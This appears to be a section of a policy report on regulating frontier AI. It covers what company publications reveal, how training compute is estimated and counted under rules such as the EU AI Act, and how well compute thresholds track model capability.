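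A company also has to publish an invention to patent it, so a training method it keeps secret will appear in neither its papers nor its patents. Patents therefore cannot replace the papers that companies now withhold for competitive reasons.

Stanford HAI's current patent figures are by country, so a regulator can't use them to compare OpenAI with Google. Tencent led Microsoft and Google on patents in 2023, but none of the largest training runs that Cottier and colleagues highlighted was Tencent's. A regulator who used patents to find frontier developers could easily have started with Tencent rather than a company responsible for one of those runs.

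### Counting safety research

A regulator might also want to know how much a company invests in making its models safe. One possible measure is the share of its papers that concern safety, including papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for understanding a model's internal workings, and defences against misuse.

Classifying papers as safety or capability work takes judgement. Instruction tuning, which Cottier and colleagues credited to OpenAI, trains a model to do what users ask. A paper on it could count as safety work because it makes the model easier to control, or as capability work because it makes the model more useful. A company's ranking could depend on a few such decisions.

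A larger problem is that companies have more reason to publish some kinds of research than others. Safety papers can improve a company's reputation and often reveal little that helps competitors, while papers on better training methods can help a rival catch up. DeepMind's reported embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI, so it probably delays papers on training methods more than safety papers.

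Safety's share of a company's published papers can rise even if the company puts no more effort into safety. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 others, so safety is 10% of its research. If it publishes 80% of the safety work and 20% of the rest, it has 80 safety papers and 180 others, and safety makes up 31% of its papers. If it then becomes more secretive and publishes only 5% of its other work, it has 80 safety papers and 45 others, and safety's share rises to 64%.

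Publication counts can also understate a company's safety work. A company may withhold a safety paper because it describes a working attack, or because it makes the company's own model look bad, as DeepMind researchers reportedly experienced. Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort, since one paper may take two people a month while another takes 50 people a year and a lot of computing power.

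How a company divides its staff and compute between safety and other work would be more direct evidence of its effort than a count of its safety papers. Wan and colleagues' index includes an indicator for whether developers disclose how they allocate compute among their teams. A count of safety papers can still help a regulator learn which problems a company has worked on and whom to ask about them.

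### Inferences that still hold

Publications remain good evidence of where a public technique came from. Cottier and colleagues' method of tracing techniques would still work for one published today, but it would give only the latest possible date of discovery. A paper from March shows that its authors knew the technique by then, but they may have used it privately for months, and another company may have discovered it earlier without disclosing it. Under a six-month embargo, publication would normally come at least half a year after discovery.

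Publications can also establish a minimum for what a company can do. A detailed paper with reproducible results is strong evidence that the company has the ability it describes, and a regulator could reasonably ask to examine the model behind it. A lack of papers does not show the limits of a company's abilities, because a company such as DeepMind could publish nothing on a subject either because it has made no progress or because it has made a great deal.

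For the same reason, paper counts, adoption counts and patents can no longer support a ranking of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company may publish a different share of its research, and outsiders do not know those shares, so a regulator cannot tell whether a company with fewer papers has slowed down or become more secretive.

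## How is a model's training compute measured?

The two standard ways to calculate training compute are from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the hours that the chips ran. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, and the European Commission (2025) explains them in its guidelines for companies that need to work out whether a model crosses the AI Act's threshold. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both methods on it.

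### Counting operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training it repeatedly predicts the next token. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the usual formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes two operations, one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the result to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to reduce the error, takes four. One multiplication and one addition are used to calculate how the parameter should change, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer of the network.

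Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure for pre-training in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

D includes a token every time the model trains on it. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Data matters as much as size in the formula, so a small model can need more compute than a larger one. Another of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. A model with 3.8 billion parameters that trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, a little over half as much.

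The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage, which takes more compute for longer passages. A benchmarking guide from NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B on a single passage of 8,192 tokens. The formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, so NVIDIA's figure is 9% higher. At NVIDIA's rate, all of pre-training would have taken about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

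Attention can account for a larger share of training compute in smaller models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, uses the formula and gets 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on making training runs more predictable, gives 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP for a Llama model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The second figure is probably higher mostly because it includes attention.

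An unrealistic assumption about passage length can move a model's compute estimate across a legal threshold. *Scaling with Collapse* lists Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, at 1.29 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The formula gives only 3.5 × 10²⁴. The higher figure is roughly what results from assuming that every training passage was about 131,000 tokens long. That seems unlikely, because training on long passages takes a lot of compute. Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B's main pre-training and lengthened them only in a later stage. The Commission offers the formula only for dense models large enough that attention adds negligible compute.

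The formula can also overestimate compute. The original Transformer of 2017 had about 213 million parameters, but almost 30% were in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no multiplication. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Such tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters in the largest models, so this error matters less there.

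### Counting chip time

The second method needs no information about the model's design:

C = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs, and Meta measured 38–43% during Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training.

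Meta's model card puts the training time for this model at 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. According to NVIDIA, an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At 40% utilisation, the result is:

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 16% more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the first method. Part of the difference is the compute used for attention, which the first method omits. The rest probably comes from lost time. Meta measured utilisation while training was running, but the chips also sat idle or repeated work after faults. Over one 54-day period, training stopped 466 times, mostly because of hardware problems. Meta says useful training still took up more than 90% of the time.

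These two explanations are enough to reconcile the figures. Each of Meta's chips ran at about 400 trillion operations per second in the main configuration. At that speed, the total of 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes attention, would take 28.7 million chip-hours, or 93% of the hours Meta reported. The agreement may be partly luck, since the reported hours could include some post-training.

An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would get a wider range, from 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% to 5.5 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Meta also published a total of 39.3 million chip-hours for all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and it would be easy to use that total for the largest model by mistake, which would give 5.6 × 10²⁵. Wrongly assuming that training used FP8, an 8-bit number format, would double the estimate to 8.8 × 10²⁵, because the H100's peak speed is twice as high in that format.

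Estimates based on chip time can be very misleading, as one of the Commission's own examples shows. A language model with a billion parameters trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total by the first method, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. The chips probably ran far below 50% utilisation or spent much of their time on something else, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from. In either case, the figure isn't directly comparable with the Commission's figures for the other language models, which come from the first method.

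### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts do no work on that token. *UberWeb* and Epoch AI therefore use the number of active parameters, those that process a given token, in place of the total:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D

A model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion on each token takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

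An outsider therefore needs to know how many parameters are active, so a company that announces only the total has not disclosed enough. The chip-time method works the same way for both designs because it depends on what the chips did, not on how the model is built.

### Adding post-training

Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP covers only pre-training. Meta then fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. It also had models generate several answers to the same prompt and kept the best for training, a technique called rejection sampling.

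Training on these examples takes six operations per parameter for each token, as in pre-training. Generating an answer takes only two, because there is no backward pass. A rough formula for this kind of post-training is therefore:

C ≈ (2 × P × tokens generated) + (6 × P × tokens trained on)

Suppose a dense model with 405 billion parameters generates 100 answers to each of 10 million prompts. Each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and the developer trains the model on the best 10 answers to each prompt. Generating the trillion tokens takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and training on the 100 billion tokens in the chosen answers takes another 2.4 × 10²³. The total is just over 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3% of the model's pre-training compute.

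Most of that compute went into generating answers that the developer threw away. If the developer counted only the answers it kept, it would put post-training at about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the real amount. Reinforcement learning can repeat this cycle of generating and training many times, so its share of the total depends heavily on how long the developer runs it.

Chips run further below their peak speed when generating text than when training, as they did for EngGPT2, so the chip-time method needs a separate utilisation figure for each. A company that applied its pre-training utilisation to all its chip-hours would overstate its post-training compute.

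Databases also differ in how they record post-training compute. Epoch AI lists compute for fine-tuning in a separate column from the main training figure. Two totals for the same model can therefore differ even if both are correct.

### What to include in the total

A company's choice of what to count can change the total more than its choice of method. Epoch AI's original method article defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system. This leaves out earlier experiments, which can be extensive. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly run.

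In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they use to develop a model. They worry that a company facing a legal threshold would move work into whatever category the rules exempt. The European Commission also generally expects developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it makes more exceptions for work that contributes only indirectly to the final model.

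| Type of compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something | Leave out | Count if they were part of the project |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Leave out | Count |
| Training an open model that another developer released and this one builds on | Count | Leave out |
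| Fine-tuning solely to make the model safer | Count | Leave out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose a company trains three versions with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases one. Casper and colleagues would count all three, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission would probably count only the released version if the other two contributed nothing beyond what staff learned from them, which would put the company below the EU's threshold. Counting all three makes it harder to hide work, but requires a rule for where one project ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues accept that it will remain unclear how to count basic research, which may help many later models.

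**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If this text is private, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for samples the developer rejected. It exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Casper and colleagues exempt free, open resources from other developers for a similar reason. But they suggest regulators might still count anything the developer itself released recently, for instance in the previous six months. Otherwise a company could leave a half-finished model or dataset out of its total by publishing it first.

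**Distillation.** In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters:

| What the total includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the model itself | 1.34 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus running the teacher on the training data | 2.46 × 10²⁴ |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 5.80 × 10²⁴ |

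The added amounts are consistent with a calculation that assumes the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, the larger model in the same family. The highest total is more than four times the lowest, though all three are for the same model with the same test scores. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but would probably count the compute used to run it, since running it contributes directly to what the smaller model learns.

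Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 to argue that a model's training compute should include the compute used to train its teacher, the model it learned from. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, another of the company's models, from which V3 had partly learned. If a company kept its largest model private and released only a distilled version, the Commission's method would give the released model a low compute total even though much of its ability came from the larger one.

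Counting the teacher's compute causes the opposite problem. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. If the 8-billion-parameter model's total included all of its teacher's compute, it would rise from less than 10²⁴ FLOP to almost 4 × 10²⁵. But the smaller model is much weaker, scoring 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 87% for the 405B model. Casper and colleagues don't propose a way to divide a teacher's compute among the models that learn from it.

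**Reused models.** If a developer starts from an existing model's parameters or merges several models, the Commission adds the compute that went into the originals. A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B would therefore start with a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This doesn't automatically make the company responsible for the modified model as a provider under the AI Act. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, explains that the modification would normally have to use more than a third of the original's training compute. For this model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company couldn't know or estimate the original figure, the cutoff would be a third of the EU's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

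Casper and colleagues want to exempt work that only reduces risks to society from the count, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. They acknowledge that companies could describe ordinary improvements as safety work, and would require a justification that an auditor can check. The Commission exempts tests that don't improve the model, but counts any computation that changes its parameters.

Some developers also save memory by deleting intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the count from six operations per parameter to eight, an increase of a third. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, both exclude these repeated operations, and the Forum also excludes discarded versions of a model. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions create loopholes, but repeated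 calculations are a weak example because they save memory without making the finished model more capable.

**Number formats.** Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, the total for a given model and dataset stays the same, even though training may take about half as long. If 8-bit operations counted half as much, a developer could cut its reported total by changing format without training the model any less.

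The Commission lets developers choose their own method, provided that they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The two results for Llama 3.1 405B are well within that margin. But a company could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and meet the accuracy requirement even if the true total were 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the EU's threshold. The Commission said it would review its guidelines when practical experience or changes in technology made that necessary, and might then amend or withdraw them. It does not appear to have revised these counting rules in 2026.

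### Estimating from outside

Outsiders use the same two methods but have to guess some of the inputs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows a model's size and training data, because the chip-time method usually requires a guess about utilisation. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, Epoch AI used a blog post's figure of roughly 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. It assumed a 16-bit format and 30% utilisation, which gave about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

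When developers don't report the number format, Epoch AI assumes the most likely one. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported a week of training on one V100 chip, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for AI calculations. Epoch AI says those details could change the result by a factor of four, so it treats such an estimate as accurate only to within a factor of 10. When only the utilisation figure is missing, the estimate is usually accurate to within a factor of three.

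**Test scores.** If a company discloses almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI can estimate the compute by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute and reads off how much compute would normally produce the model's score. It then combines the estimates from many tests and checks that they stay reasonable when some scores are left out.

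This method assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used for comparison. Epoch AI tries to reduce the error by choosing models with similar efficiency. But if a company has found a better training method, the estimate of its model's compute will be too high. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts ability, because they are calculated by assuming that it does. Epoch AI labels them so that researchers can exclude them.

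OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its models after pre-training, a measure of how well they predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar results, although they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, except for the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, an estimate based on GPT-5.2's test scores could greatly overstate its pre-training compute. However, OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text for the measurement, and Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artefact.

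**Power and data centres.** Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and permits, and estimates how much power a training run draws with this formula:

power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × building overhead

A training run's power draw can be estimated by multiplying the chips' total rated power by two overhead factors. The server factor, which Epoch AI sets at 1.82, covers the other equipment in each server. The building factor, which was about 1.09 in 2024, covers cooling and similar uses. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts, so the run would have drawn about 23 megawatts.

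An outsider can also run the calculation in reverse, using a site's power supply to estimate how many chips it could support. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic, had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 800,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site's actual computing power is equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, which is reasonably close given that chips differ in computing power per watt.

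If a company used all of that capacity for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If it used only a tenth, the total would be about 2.2 × 10²⁶. Satellite images can't show how much of the capacity a run used, so they are much better evidence of the largest model a company could train than of any model it has trained.

**Company totals.** Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. The figures include rented chips because some developers own little of the hardware they use (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. These totals combine research, training and serving users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), so they can show which companies have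 grown but not how much compute was used to train a particular model.

### The missing estimates for 2026

In September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run a year later. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026.

The unchanged record is weak evidence that training runs have stopped growing. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Companies could have trained models on that scale without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. Or they could have kept individual runs smaller and put more of their compute into experiments or customer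 use. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models fall below the US state threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP fits the second explanation for that company, but it doesn't give any model's total compute.

The newer outside data on chip counts and perplexity isn't enough to calculate how many operations went into a model. Chip counts show that the leading companies have enough hardware for very large runs, and perplexity shows how well pre-training worked. To calculate the number of operations, an outsider would need the number of active parameters and training tokens, or the chip-hours, number format and utilisation, along with a separate account of post-training. The developers have these figures for their own models.

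## How well does training compute predict capability and risk?

A law that picks out models by their training compute works only if models trained with more compute can generally do more, including more harm. On average they can do more, but models trained with the same compute differ widely in what they can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. How dangerous a model is also depends on more than its abilities.

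### Scaling laws

The best-known evidence that compute matters comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's error. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in the work behind the "Chinchilla" rule:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. P and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the formula for training compute, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow.

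Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and a model has a loss of 2.1, made up of 1.7 for E and 0.2 for each of the other terms. Giving it ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times as much compute. Each of the two smaller terms halves, and the loss falls to 1.9. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it only to 1.8. More compute reliably reduces the loss, but each further reduction takes far more compute than the last.

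Loss is an average over every kind of text, so it is weak evidence about any particular skill. A model could get much better at planning a cyberattack while its average loss barely moved, because few of the tokens are about cyberattacks. The formula also doesn't specify the loss at which a given skill appears. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, models with more compute sometimes scored lower than models with less. Models that had not been post-trained were already close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, but far behind on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Pre-training loss therefore probably indicates what a model knows better than how well it can reason. OpenAI's perplexity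 figures, which are about the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, also suggest this.

### Compute and test scores

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) plots training compute against models' scores on two tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, but the scores were much more scattered.

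Five of the models in Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond give an idea of the spread:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

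DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute. Uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute probably doesn't explain this. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much narrower than the general range for its confidence grade, and even the bottom is eight times DeepSeek-V2's compute. DeepSeek-V2 also beat Qwen1.5 72B by 13 points with slightly less compute, a larger gap than the trend predicts from a tenfold increase in compute.

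Part of the spread in scores comes from release dates. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperform older ones trained with equal compute. Newer models have also tended to use more training compute, and Epoch AI finds that general capabilities correlate strongly with both compute and release date, so a simple plot cannot separate their effects. Some of the spread also comes from the test. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6% when guessing would have scored about 25%, probably because it didn't follow the required answer format.

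The trend also leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Estimates would also be missing for the closed frontier models of 2026, so nobody outside the companies can currently check whether the trend holds for the models that most concern regulators.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the other influences. They used a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, to divide the differences in MMLU-Pro scores among compute, release period, developer and a remainder specific to each model. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would be expected to raise a score of 20% to about 36% and a score of 50% to about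 69%.

Even so, compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, or 45% among major developers. Another 32–47%, depending on the sample, was specific to each model. Efficiency varied widely even among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶.

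Compute mattered much more for the very best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of the top model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, to its compute, and 88% for the top model in the last, GPT-4.5. Each percentage rests on one model, and the second may be too high. The researchers estimate that the top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Starting from Llama 2 70B's 8 × 10²³ FLOP, that would give GPT-4.5 about 4 × 10²⁷, or eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, as it does in the regression. The basic result is still plausible, because no developer in the data reached the top without a very large training run.

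The best score achievable with a given amount of compute may be more useful to a regulator than the average score. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from thousands of models by fitting a curve that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 42% for GPQA, 54% for MATH Level 5 and 56% for MMLU-Pro. When they tested the curve on the next generation of open models, the share below it was within two percentage points of 98% on four of six tests, but the best mathematics score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

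This is encouraging for using compute as a rough ceiling on capability. However, each check looked only about three months ahead, and a statute has to last for years. Ignoring compute also increased the error less than one might expect. Across all six tests, a single fixed ceiling missed the target by 3.6 percentage points on later models, compared with 2.2 for the compute-based curve.

### Algorithmic efficiency

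Better training methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and they estimate that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3 to as much as 60 each year. The estimates vary partly because they measure different things.

The estimate of about 3 times comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The paper adds "effective" model size and "effective" data to the scaling law and lets both grow exponentially with the calendar year. The growth rates that best fit the observed losses indicate how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same loss. By this estimate, the compute needed halves about every eight months.

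Other approaches have produced similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study of falling prices for open models, which also found about 3-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware, and a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold, from a 2024 study. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers cut compute needs 7.5-fold between the first and last periods they studied, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

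Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6 times a year. They first combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then used this formula, in which F is training compute:

capability = k × log F + b

The slope k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is how good its training methods are. The slope was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within the same Llama family, because Meta trained these with the same methods. The average was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

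The least certain part of the estimate is the slope, which measures how much capability rises with training compute. Using the slope from the first Llama family, methods improve 5 times a year. Llama 2 gives 4 times and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When extra compute appears to add little capability, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

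The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and draws a line through the models that were the most efficient for their time. It estimates that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which it calls catch-up progress. For example, DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4's GPQA Diamond score with a twentieth of the compute, 11 months after the version of GPT-4 in the table.

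Mertens and colleagues' data suggest that estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given score falls depend heavily on which models researchers include. Among major developers, the least training compute used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or about 90-fold a year. Later models may also owe more of their scores to training on similar questions, and reasoning models use extra inference compute that a count of training operations leaves out. Both would make progress look faster than it was.

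Researchers agree less about what caused the gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual training techniques and found that the gains depend on scale. They could account for a 3,360-fold improvement over about a decade for the largest models, but only about 20-fold for very small ones that use 10¹⁶ FLOP. But Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency gains matter most for smaller models. The two results are compatible if small models have improved mainly through better data and learning from larger models, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did not cover. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may account for most of the progress, and warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates nearly tenfold.

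### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

If efficiency grows g times a year, a capability that needs C₀ FLOP today will need C₀ / gᵗ after t years. It will need a tenth as much when gᵗ = 10, so:

t = log 10 / log g

| Growth in efficiency per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed three years later for a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
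| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

At the lowest rate in the table, a capability that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would need less than half of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold three years later. The last row is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip running at full speed could perform that much computation in less than three weeks. A rate of 60 times a year may describe a short period or a low level of ability, but regulators shouldn't extrapolate it over several years at the frontier.

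How much this matters depends on what a regulator is worried about. If the training compute of the largest models kept growing about fivefold a year, the leading developers' largest models would exceed any fixed compute threshold by more each year. A regulator who mainly wants to see new abilities when they first appear would then lose little by relying on such a threshold.

A regulator worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, has a harder problem. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4. Developers could reproduce it below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about a year and a half if efficiency grew 3 times a year, or 11 months if it grew 6 times. The regulator would have that long to study the ability and prepare defences. Lowering the threshold every year would give the regulator more time, but would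 also cover more and more models that can't do anything new.

In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, a company the thresholds affect, think periodically updating the thresholds could account for more efficient pre-training if that were the only change. They are mainly concerned that developers now improve models in ways that pre-training compute does not capture.

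### Reasoning training

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have added reasoning training, a form of post-training that mostly uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through problems at length before it answers.

Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on GPQA Diamond at its high setting. GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on, scored 48%. On MATH Level 5, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. On Denain's trend, a 29-point gain on GPQA Diamond would normally go with about 260 times as much compute, and 10% more compute would add half a point.

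The comparison overstates the effect of reasoning training alone, because o1 also uses more inference compute for each answer. The compute figures are also guesses. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

A regulator who ranked models' capabilities by training compute could get the order wrong. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. That gap is about as large as a typical year's progress at the frontier.

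One reply is that reasoning training works only on a model that is already strong, so large pre-training runs may remain necessary for the most dangerous abilities. Another is that reasoning training may soon use enough compute to show up in the total. Epoch AI says this compute has grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with 4 to 5 times a year for pre-training, and could eventually make up most of a frontier model's training compute. The total a law measures would include this growth only if the law counts post-training. Even then, it would count a unit of compute equally in reasoning training and pre-training, although the two can add very different amounts of ability.

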